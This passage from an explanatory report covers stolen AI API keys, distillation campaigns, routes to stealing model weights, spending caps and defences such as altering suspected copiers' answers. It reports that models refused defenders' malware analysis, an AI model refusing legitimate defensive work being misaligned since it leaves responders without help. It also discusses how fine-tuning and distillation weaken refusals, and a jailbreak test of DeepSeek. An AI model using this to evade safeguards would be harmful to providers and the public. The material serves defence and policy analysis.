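| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Each provider's own requests on the exposed keys, with prompts if it has kept them | Requests to the other two, and what happened to the answers |
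| Key owners | Charges, usage, and records from their own programs | Requests on other victims' keys |
| A reseller, if there was one | Buyers, payments and perhaps saved answers | What buyers did with the answers |
| Whoever collected the answers | Training data and training records | Possibly how a supplier got the keys |

The providers' request logs are the most important evidence. Using OpenCode's list of exposed keys, each provider could examine the requests from all its affected keys together. This is much easier than finding an extraction campaign among a million accounts, because the investigators already know which keys to suspect.

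They would still have to remove the owners' requests, which can be difficult when the owner is a heavy user. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR struggled to distinguish the thief's requests from its own evaluations because its researchers routinely generated so much traffic. OpenCode's customers have a similar problem because they use models for coding, and a distiller who wants examples of coding and tool use would send requests much like theirs.

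If the team had used the key only through Console, comparing Console's log with the provider's would identify the thief's requests. If the team had also used the key in other programs, it would have to supply those programs' records too.

The three providers could publish enough to test the claim without revealing customers' prompts. For each provider, a useful summary would give:

- the number of exposed keys that somebody misused
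- the dates of the first and last unexplained requests
- the models and the number of tokens involved
- the share of requests that repeated the same kind of task across several keys

Even complete request logs would show only that someone collected answers suitable for training. To establish that a laboratory trained on them, investigators would need its training records, a witness or distinctive evidence in a later model. Evidence of collection could reasonably support OpenCode's claim of a distillation attack, but not a claim that a particular laboratory benefited.

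### Safety filters and the responders

OpenCode's team used AI agents to defend its systems while the attacks continued. UA.News reports that models analysing malicious code began to refuse the work because it triggered their safety filters.

A defender who wants to know what a piece of malware does may send the same code and question as a criminal who wants to improve it, and a filter that checks only the request has little basis for telling them apart. Responders also can't easily leave out the suspicious parts, since they need to understand them.

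OpenCode later gained access to Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for verified users. The programme's models are less likely to refuse requests about defensive cybersecurity, and Raad said they improved the team's ability to investigate. Through verification, the provider learns who is asking and for what kind of work, which it can't learn from the request alone.

Raad's account is the only evidence of how much difference the access made. UA.News doesn't say which models refused, how often, or how long the team waited for approval. The intruder had already entered the old system, and OpenCode had warned its users by the morning of 17 October, so it would be wrong to conclude that the refusals let the intruder take more keys.

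A company that stores other people's keys should arrange vetted access to a model in advance, and keep analysts and tools that can examine malware without a commercial model. Vetted accounts also need stronger protection than ordinary ones, because a thief who stole a login could use a model with fewer refusals as well as run up the bill.

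## What stolen credentials expose beyond the bill

A thief used METR's stolen API key for about three weeks, but the key worked only with public models. METR (2026) investigated with outside security consultants and believes the thief reached no sensitive information. According to Infosecurity Magazine, METR didn't pay for the usage because the model's developer had supplied free credits. A thief with a more powerful credential could have taken private files or even a trained model without adding much to the bill.

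### How far each credential reaches

A customer's API key normally lets its holder send requests to a model and receive answers, but not copy the model's weights. The provider stores the weights as files, copies them to servers, and loads them into the memory of the servers' chips. To steal the weights, an intruder has to read the stored files, intercept them on their way to a server, or run code on a server that has loaded them. OpenAI said it sold access through an API partly "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

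The danger therefore depends on what a credential can read:

| Stolen credential | What the thief can reach | Can the thief copy weights? |
|---|---|---|
| API key limited to queries | Answers from the models the key can call | No |
| API key that can also read files or use tuned models | Uploaded documents, training examples and the tuned model's answers | Usually not |
| Cloud credential that can read storage | Databases, saved prompts and any model files stored there | Yes, the company's own |
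| Employee's credential inside a provider | Whatever the employee's role allows | Possibly, including those of the provider's best models |

Researchers have recovered only one layer of some large language models by querying them, so a stolen key that only allows queries doesn't give a thief all the weights.

A company can tune a model by training it further on its own examples. A provider that hosts the tuned model usually lets the customer query it but not download it, so a thief with the customer's key can't download it either. The training examples may be easier to steal. If the company uploaded them as files and never deleted them, a thief whose key has permission to read files could download them and use them to tune another model.

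A company that runs its own model often stores the weights in cloud storage. Encryption protects the files from someone who copies the disk, but a thief who steals a cloud identity with permission to read and decrypt them can get usable weights. Some companies store only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a larger model. If the larger model is open, a thief can download it and combine it with the adapter. An adapter for a closed model such as Claude is of little use to a thief, because the customer's storage doesn't contain the larger model.

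To reach the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a thief needs access to the systems of the provider or of a cloud host that runs the model. Most employees there do not need to read the weight files, because they can use the model through internal software that returns only answers. A thief with an ordinary employee's login would probably need further permissions to reach the weights.

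### The healthcare organisation and the extortionists

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy* (8 September 2026) covers thefts of companies' own models. In one case, intruders took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless the organisation paid, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, on ITmedia's Japanese site @IT, reports that they also took company data and AI research data.

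The press accounts don't make clear how the intruders got in, how large the model was or whether the organisation paid. The case is good evidence that criminals steal companies' models, but it doesn't establish that a stolen credential led to the theft.

Mandiant worked on several such extortion cases in the second quarter of 2026, involving technology, healthcare and media companies in North America and Europe, SiliconANGLE reports. At a company that makes AI tools for generating media, attackers stole source code, prompts, model scripts, secrets and "skills" (reusable instructions for AI agents), according to SecurityBrief US. A competitor could learn a lot about the company's product from this material, even without the model's weights. The attackers could also use the stolen secrets to get back in if the company didn't replace them.

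An extortionist doesn't need the hardware or expertise to run a stolen model, because the threat works as long as the owner fears publication. Revoking the credential stops further copying but doesn't recover the files, and a victim who pays can't check that the thief has deleted every copy.

These victims lost their own models, and the press accounts contain no sign that the attackers reached the weights of Gemini or another frontier model. Google Threat Intelligence Group earlier reported no direct attacks on such models by state-backed groups, but that is weak reassurance because the most capable intruders often go undetected for years.

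### RAND's routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of weight theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Several of these attacks start with credentials, such as tricking an employee into giving up a login, using an exposed password or widening the permissions of an account the attacker already controls. Others include finding a less secure copy of the weights, bribing an employee, compromising a supplier and breaking into a building.

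RAND's study also includes model extraction and distillation because it covers imitating a model as well as stealing its files. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

Stealing the weights lets an attacker avoid most of the cost of building a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The attacker would still need computing power to run the model and would need to know its architecture, or how its layers are arranged. RAND thinks an attacker might be able to work that out from the weights.

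RAND proposes five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last. The first four include these measures:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a record of access |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, and approval by several people for sensitive access |
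| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |

SL5 should protect a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions.

Protection against a stolen employee login changes most between RAND's SL2 and SL3. At SL2, a provider uses strong authentication, including hardware security keys, but assumes that the people who log in are honest. At SL3, it also prepares for insiders by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and making it hard to copy the weights through the permitted software. These measures also work against an outsider using an employee's account.

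SL3 also limits how many requests the same credentials can make, which should slow extraction. But the average account in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February sent about 667 requests, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not have stopped it.

RAND presents the levels as a starting point for security teams and doesn't claim that meeting one guarantees protection. The levels are based partly on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the abilities of advanced state attackers.

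Since RAND published the study, providers have reported large distillation campaigns, so extraction by querying is no longer mainly a matter of expert speculation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, extends RAND's work to the methods and design knowledge that developers use to improve their models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five matching security levels.

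This knowledge is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. A thief might learn something important from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Someone who steals an employee's login could therefore do serious damage even without access to model files. RAND thinks most frontier developers might already use the measures in the lower levels, since these closely follow normal industry practice.

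### Two terabytes of weights, forty gigabytes of text

Weights usually take up far more space than the answers a distiller collects. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and its provider stores each one in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Now suppose a distiller collects 10 million answers with an average of 1,000 tokens each. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token:

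10,000,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 40 gigabytes

The text is one-fiftieth the size of the weights and would fit on an ordinary memory stick. The difference is smaller when the exchanges are longer. Nathan Lambert estimates that the traffic Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, which would be between 600 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes.

Weights are easier to guard because they are larger. An intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection would need almost four and a half hours to copy two terabytes. If the hardware limited data leaving the storage system to one megabyte per second, the copy would take about 23 days, giving the provider much longer to notice. A distiller's 40 gigabytes leave as answers to requests, through a connection the provider has to keep open for its customers.

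The text can be valuable despite its small size because the distiller doesn't need a complete copy of the model. A student model that already writes well may need only good examples of a particular skill, such as fixing software. The distiller can also choose a smaller student that costs less to run. Someone who steals the trillion-parameter model needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights at that precision.

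Stolen weights contain all of the model's abilities, including those the thief doesn't yet know about. Someone who distills the model trains only on its outputs, which cover only the subjects in the prompts, and may get a much weaker model. The outputs are most useful to a developer with a specific gap to fill, while the weights are more useful to someone who wants the original's full performance and has the hardware to run it.

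### Stored prompts, files and databases

In the simplest kind of API, each request contains all the text the model needs, and a thief with the key can't read the owner's past prompts, even if the provider has kept them. Some services also store files and conversations for later use, and a stolen key may give access to these, as some of Google's old website keys did.

A stolen cloud credential can also expose saved prompts and answers, which companies often keep in cloud storage so they can investigate misuse, if it lets the thief read that storage. Customer-service prompts may contain names, complaints and account details. Coding prompts may contain private source code and sometimes passwords that a developer pasted in by mistake.

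In the Google Cloud intrusion that began with an exposed GitHub access token, the intruder searched for credentials. According to @IT, the intruder also started a notebook, a tool for running code interactively, and ran a retrieval pipeline on the victim's data. Such a pipeline finds relevant documents and adds them to a prompt so a model can answer questions about them. An intruder could use one to search a large collection of company files quickly, but @IT doesn't report what the data contained or whether the intruder took it out of the cloud.

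Private data can also be exposed through a system unrelated to the stolen key. METR ran a public website for viewing transcripts of its tests, and a flaw in it could have let outsiders reach unpublished evaluation data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the database also contained sensitive model data that METR had loaded by accident. An independent researcher reported the flaw. Attackers had probed the same part of the website in May 2026 but didn't appear to have found it. An investigation limited to METR's stolen key would have missed this more serious risk to its data.

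A bill is weak evidence of whether a thief read files. Downloading a few thousand documents may cost less than a single long request to a model, and the cloud host may not have recorded the download. Amazon's audit log, for example, doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns that option on. Without those records, the owner of a leaked cloud credential has to assume the thief read everything it gave access to.

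### Harmful requests in the victim's name

The provider's records connect each request to the key owner's account. If a thief asks for malware or illegal images, the owner may first learn of the theft from a warning or suspension for requests they didn't make. Storm-2139's customers, for instance, made their images with keys that belonged to other companies.

People who see the harmful content usually can't tell whose key produced it, so the owner's reputation may suffer little unless the case becomes public. The provider and the police can more easily trace the content to the owner. @IT warns that a company may indirectly help attackers commit a crime when they use its stolen AI access against other targets. This doesn't make the company legally responsible, but it may have to explain the requests.

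The owner's best evidence is a record of what its own programs sent. If the harmful requests came from an unfamiliar network address at 3 a.m., and the owner's programs never contacted the model at that hour, the owner has a good case that a thief sent them. This is harder to show when staff share one key across many programs.

### Whether distilled copies refuse harmful requests

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make dangerous abilities available with fewer protections. It based this claim on reasoning about how distillation works and published no refusal tests of the distilled models.

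The argument is strongest for safeguards outside the model. A provider may use separate classifiers to block dangerous requests, and its staff can review accounts and ban those that keep sending them. A distiller who copies the model's answers doesn't get the classifiers or the staff.

However, a student can learn refusals that come from the model's own training. If the collected answers include many refusals, training on them should teach the student to refuse similar requests. But a distiller who wants solutions to programming problems has little reason to ask for harmful content and may delete any refusals as useless. The student's behaviour then depends mainly on its earlier training and on any safety training the developer adds later.

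Training a model on another model's answers can unintentionally weaken its refusals, even when the examples are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) further trained two models that already refused most harmful requests. One training set was Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers from an OpenAI model. After training on it, the share of harmful requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from under 1% to about 16% for Meta's Llama 2 chat model, and from about 6% to over 30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models still avoided giving a fully harmful answer to most of these requests.

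*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that DeepSeek had openly made by training existing models on the output of its own R1. A distilled model was less safe than the safety-trained model it was based on. This experiment is closer to the disputed cases because the training used examples of reasoning. However, R1 had weaker safeguards than the American model in the same tests, so the result doesn't show how a model trained on Claude's output would behave.

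The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested models from DeepSeek, one of the accused companies. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reports that when tested with a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The test doesn't identify the cause of this difference. DeepSeek may have done less safety training, which would produce the same result without any distillation.

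The measurements support the claim that training on another model's answers can weaken a student's existing refusals, which is narrower than Anthropic's claim. To test Anthropic's claim, researchers would need to send the same harmful requests to the original model and to the student before and after distillation. They would also need to test the finished product, since a developer can restore refusals with further safety training. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can still run the model without outside filters and train it to refuse less. That risk applies to every open-weight model, whether or not it was distilled from another model.

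## How access is cut off and the loss limited

A key owner who discovers a theft should respond in this order:

1. Revoke the key at the provider.
2. Find and remove any keys or accounts that the intruder created.
3. Put a new key into every program that used the old one.
4. Review the logs.
5. Settle the bill.

Advice differs on whether to create the new key before revoking the old one. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Safeguard told OpenCode's users to create it first, which shortens the interruption to the owner's programs. Zeabur, a company that hosts customers' applications, told its customers to revoke first after a breach of its own. Creating a key takes minutes, so doing that first delays revocation only slightly. Updating every program can take hours, and a thief who spends $100,000 a day spends about $4,200 an hour. Most owners should therefore accept an interruption rather than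 leave the old key working while they update their programs.

### Four minutes to a new key

Zeabur's timeline shows why the second step matters. Lin (2026) explains in *August 2026 security incident* that the intruder entered through a flaw in a chat program that a customer ran on Zeabur's shared servers, then found an administrator's key in a cache. The key had no expiry date and no limits on what it could do.

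| Time since the first unusual request | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | The intruder uses the administrator's key |
| 4 minutes | The intruder creates a new key for AI Hub, a Zeabur service that bills for use |
| About 3 hours | The intruder logs in to Zeabur's Amazon cloud with its most powerful key |
| About 9 hours | Bulk reading of customers' stored settings begins |
| 24 hours | Zeabur receives the first report of an abused API key |
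| About 30 hours | Zeabur sends its first warning to customers |
| About 38 hours | Zeabur sends a second, wider warning |

By the time anyone reported abuse, the intruder also held cloud and database credentials, so cancelling the administrator's key would not have been enough. Zeabur revoked the AI Hub keys that the intruder had created and found no sign that anyone had used them.

In its first warning, Zeabur underestimated how many customers' keys the intruder had read. A customer who replaced only the keys listed in that warning could have left other stolen keys working. Zeabur later recommended that customers replace every valid credential they had ever stored in its environment variables, including those not listed in a warning.

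### Why a new stored value leaves the old key working

Vercel's *April 2026 security incident* (2026) describes a similar theft at another hosting company. An intruder took over an employee's account through Context.ai, an outside AI tool, and read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

Suppose one of those variables held a model key called A. The owner creates key B at the provider and replaces A with B in Vercel's settings. The owner's application now sends B, but the provider will still accept A from the thief until the owner revokes it there. For the same reason, Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even their whole account, would not make the stolen keys safe.

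The owner also has to update the application, or it will keep sending a key that no longer works. Lin tells customers to redeploy their services after changing the settings, since a running program may still hold the old value. As a last step, Safeguard recommends sending a request with the old key to check that the provider rejects it.

A warning about a leaked key can arrive before anyone explains the leak. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) cites a Vercel customer who received a leaked-key notice from OpenAI on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel, but this is one person's report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach by then. Revoking the key on the day of the notice would have protected the owner however the key had leaked.

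### Logs and charges after the key is dead

A key may have been stolen even if there are no strange requests, because the thief may be saving it for later. Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to revoke every key they had stored in Console and to check usage from before and after the known date of the breach. Owners should save these usage records before asking for a refund. Zeabur, for example, offers compensation for abused AI keys after comparing the provider's usage records with the period of unusual activity. It asks customers not to put complete, working keys in support messages.

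Charges can keep rising after the owner revokes a key. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported $200 in new charges within 20 minutes of deleting every key. Late billing data might explain this, since some cost graphs can take up to 24 hours to update, according to Google's *Billing*. The charges could also come from another credential that the developer missed. The request times would show which explanation is right, because late billing adds charges only for requests made before the deletion.

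### What each control limits

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can reach. If a key can only query one model, the thief can run up a bill but can't read files or create more keys. Giving each project its own key also lets the owner revoke a stolen key without interrupting the other projects.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy works. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity instead of storing a permanent API key. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, an administrator tells OpenAI which outside identity service to trust and which account the program may use. The program then presents either a certificate or a short-lived, signed statement from that service. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced in June that its version was generally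 available. A thief spending $100,000 a day can spend only about $4,200 with a stolen credential that expires in an hour. But an intruder who still controls the program can keep requesting new credentials, so the owner also has to remove the intruder.

Address limits restrict where a credential works. A key that the provider accepts only from the company's servers is useless on a thief's laptop. The limit fails if the thief sends requests from inside the victim's cloud, as some intruders in Google's cases did.

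Automatic revocation shortens the time that a publicly leaked key works. GitHub (2024) agreed to forward any Anthropic credentials it found in public code to Anthropic. Anthropic's *API key best practices* explains that Anthropic then deactivates the key and emails the owner. This doesn't help when malware copies a key from a laptop and the key never appears in public.

### A $500 cap against a $50,000 loss

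A spending alert sends a message while requests continue. A hard cap makes the provider refuse further requests. The loss before the requests stop is:

loss = spending per hour × hours until the requests stop

If a thief spends $100,000 a day and the owner takes 12 hours to act on an alert, the loss is $50,000. A $500 daily cap would stop the thief after about seven minutes, limiting the loss to 1% of that amount. If the cap resets during those 12 hours, the thief can spend another $500.

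| Control, with the thief spending $100,000 a day | When requests stop | Loss within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, with no action for 12 hours | 12 hours | $50,000 |
| $500 daily cap | 7 minutes | $500 |
| $500 daily cap with a 10-minute delay | 17 minutes | About $1,200 |
| $15,000 monthly cap, still unused | 3.6 hours | $15,000 |
| $200,000 monthly cap, still unused | After 12 hours | $50,000 |

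A $15,000 monthly cap allows the same total as a $500 daily cap over 30 days, but it lets a thief spend it all in one afternoon. Both kinds of cap count the owner's usage too, so the owner's programs stop when the thief reaches the limit. A company that can't tolerate this can give its most important program a separate project and cap.

### Which providers enforce hard caps

By late 2026, the large model companies offered hard spending caps, but these were monthly. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an owner can cap an organisation or a project by entering an amount and turning on an option to enforce it. Spending may still go slightly over the limit before enforcement takes effect.

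OpenAI has not always offered hard spending limits. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* wrote that support staff had confirmed that project limits only sent notifications. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026), a blog post for a software-management company, dates the return of OpenAI's hard limits to 22 July 2026. An owner who set a limit before then should check whether it stops spending or only sends an alert.

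Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers, and customers can set lower ones. Customers with individually arranged limits have no standard monthly cap. Google caps monthly Gemini API spending by tier, starting at $250, and lets owners add a cap for each project. Accounts that pay by invoice don't get these caps. Google's billing data can be about ten minutes late, and *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* says customers are responsible for what they spend during the delay. Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly cap that is off until an administrator sets it.

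Amazon's Bedrock gives less protection by default. In August, AWS extended its detection of unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, but this only produces alerts (AWS, 2026). Customers can build a hard stop from the instructions in AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*. When spending reaches the budget, a small program adds a rule that blocks one team's role from calling models.

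An automatic spending limit can cut off access only as quickly as it receives usage data. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* compares a version that reads billing records, which arrive about an hour late, with one that reads request logs almost immediately. An intruder who can create another role or remove the rule enforcing the limit can get around either version, so the account's permissions matter as much as the budget.

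AWS is also releasing a monthly spending limit for projects to a small number of customers. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the whole project, and it deletes the project's data if the owner does nothing for 90 days. An optional control that acts before the limit is reached can delete a tuned model's weights if that model is among the project's largest costs. A customer who turned this on could lose a model because a thief had pushed spending towards the limit.

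Only one of these products has a daily cap, and it is software that customers run themselves. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes its daily, weekly and monthly caps, but a thief with the provider's key can bypass them. An owner who wants a daily limit on the key itself therefore needs a program that checks the provider's usage figures every few minutes and disables the key when usage reaches the limit.

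Rate limits are a poor substitute for a spending cap. Anthropic's highest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 allow 10 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens a minute. At the illustrative prices of $5 and $25 per million tokens, using the full limits costs $100 a minute, or $144,000 a day. Anthropic also limits how fast a customer's usage can grow from one minute to the next. This would slow a sudden burst through a rarely used key, but the growth limit doesn't apply to batch jobs.

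### Making accounts expensive for copiers

Spending caps that protect a key owner do little to stop distillation. Accounts in Anthropic's February cases averaged 667 exchanges each, which would cost about $70 at the earlier estimate of 10.5 cents per worked solution. That is well below even a $500 monthly cap.

Identity checks raise the price of each new account, and bans reduce how much the operator gets from it:

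account cost per exchange = price of an account ÷ exchanges before the ban

Suppose a verified account costs a copier $20. That adds 3 cents to each exchange if the account lasts for 667 exchanges, but 20 cents, nearly twice the price of the answer itself, if the provider bans it after 100. Verification and early bans therefore work better together. Anthropic also gives some new customers lower limits until they build up a history of use, which makes replacement accounts less useful at first but also delays honest new customers.

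Providers can also return less information. Google and OpenAI restricted the combination of features that had revealed the last layer of some models, with little effect on most customers. Hiding a model's reasoning affects honest users more, because many read it to check how the model reached an answer. Showing a summary instead is a compromise, since copiers can still learn from it.

### Sharing intelligence

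NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies they accuse automatically switch to another access route when a provider blocks one. A ban at one provider may only move the traffic to a cloud host or an aggregator, a service that sells access to many providers' models. The agencies recommend comparing records, which could reveal the move.

Suppose an operator uses one payment card for 20 accounts at each of three providers. Each provider sees only its own 20 accounts, which could belong to an ordinary company. Together, the providers would see 60 accounts collecting answers to the same problems. They could link the accounts by comparing coded versions of the card details, without exchanging prompts. A person would still need to review any match.

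Sharing information works better for stolen keys, because a hosting company can give each provider a list of the keys it stored. OpenCode notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google after its breach. Customers could also report leaks to the hosting company. If several of them receive leaked-key notices for keys they stored only with Vercel, the keys probably leaked from Vercel. The model provider can't see this pattern alone because it doesn't know where customers store their keys.

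### Altering a suspect's answers

The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make those answers less useful for training. A provider could also send suspects' requests to a weaker model without telling them. Both methods are attractive because a copier who doesn't notice them has no reason to open new accounts.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how a model chooses its next token. Their method uses a small stand-in for the copier's student model to estimate how much training on each possible token would harm the student. It then changes the model's usual choice:

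score = ln(usual probability) + λ × (estimated harm to the student)

The setting λ controls the strength of the defence, and the method turns the scores back into probabilities. (This version leaves out a setting for how random the answers are.) Suppose a model can continue a solution with a usual word, a less common word that is equally correct, or a wrong number, and the estimated harms are 0, 1 and 2:

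| Next token | No defence | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual word | 60% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Less common word | 39.9% | 64.1% | 85.9% |
| Wrong number | 0.1% | 0.4% | 11.8% |

At λ = 1, the model mostly changes its wording, but at λ = 4 it gives the wrong number more than a tenth of the time. The same conflict appeared in the experiments on mathematics problems. Students learned much less from altered reasoning than from ordinary reasoning when the teacher was about equally accurate in both cases, but stronger settings made the teacher less accurate. The provider also has to run the stand-in model while it generates each answer, which adds to its costs.

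Later methods rewrite the reasoning after the model has finished, which puts the answer at less risk. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, removed passages in which the model talks to itself and changed the order of its intermediate conclusions. The copier still got most of the benefit, with a student model of 32 billion parameters scoring 46.9% on a mathematics competition after training on the rewritten reasoning, compared with 54.2% after training on the original.

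In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) used another language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces. They report that this strongly affected student models without reducing the teacher's accuracy. They also hid a statistical mark in the reasoning that they could later detect in a student. Such a mark could give a provider better evidence of copying than the fact that a model calls itself Claude.

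These experiments don't show how well the defences would work against a laboratory that expects them. The agencies say the accused companies already run sophisticated checks on answers to detect countermeasures. A copier could send the same problem through several accounts and discard answers that disagree, or test whether the programs it receives work. Rewritten reasoning with a correct answer would pass both checks, but the copier could ask another model to rewrite it again.

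### The customer who doesn't know

A customer who is wrongly banned knows it and can appeal, but one who is wrongly given altered answers may not notice and may keep paying for them and relying on them. A programmer could put faulty code into a product, and a researcher could publish a benchmark score that understates how well the unaltered model performs.

Detection errors make this a serious objection. If a provider used the detector from the earlier example, with its 1% false-alarm rate, and altered answers for every flagged account, it would give worse answers to about 11 honest customers for each campaign account it caught. When a key is stolen, the thief and the key's owner use the same account, so the owner would receive worse answers as well as pay the thief's bill.

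Rewriting the reasoning while leaving the final answer alone does less harm than making the answer wrong. If a provider rewrites the reasoning for every customer and says so, nobody gets secretly worse treatment because of a false alarm. For suspected accounts, the provider could refuse the request or ask for proof of identity. Real copiers would learn they had been detected, but they lose the account either way, and an honest customer gets a chance to explain.

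### What the law reaches

American law is clearest on stolen keys. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation, and a thief has no permission from either the key owner or the provider. Microsoft claimed unauthorised access in its lawsuit against members of Storm-2139.

A laboratory with a fraudulent account has a better defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act than one using a stolen login, because the provider issued the login. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with valid access to information does not break the Act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had broken the Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop. A provider may therefore have a stronger claim against a laboratory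 that opens new accounts after a ban than against one it has never confronted.

The more direct claim is breach of the provider's terms, which commonly forbid using a model's answers to build a competing one. The provider has to identify who accepted the terms, show how much the breach cost it, and collect damages from a company that may be in another country. A laboratory that buys saved conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, may never have accepted the terms.

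Copyright offers little protection for a model's answers, because US law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). A trade-secret claim is more promising but uncertain. The Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of a false identity could matter more than the distillation. The provider would also have to show that answers it sells to the public reveal something secret.

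Governments can act where a private lawsuit would be slow. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreign companies involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. Using it against distillation would raise the same question of whether a model's answers contain a trade secret. The September 2026 advisory is guidance. Its three immediate recommendations are steps for American AI companies, and none is a penalty for the companies accused in it.

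### The retort about training data

Critics answer that providers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. This objection is strongest against the argument that learning from someone else's work is itself theft. A provider that claims training on copyrighted books is fair use can't easily argue that training on a model's answers, which may have no copyright, is wrong just because it learns from someone else's work.

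The retort is much weaker as a defence of how the copiers got access. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no such defence for the pirated copies it kept in a central library. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. A similar distinction would separate distillation from the false accounts and stolen keys that copiers used to carry it out. The retort also doesn't apply to a key owner who never trained a model on anyone's work but has to pay for a thief's requests.
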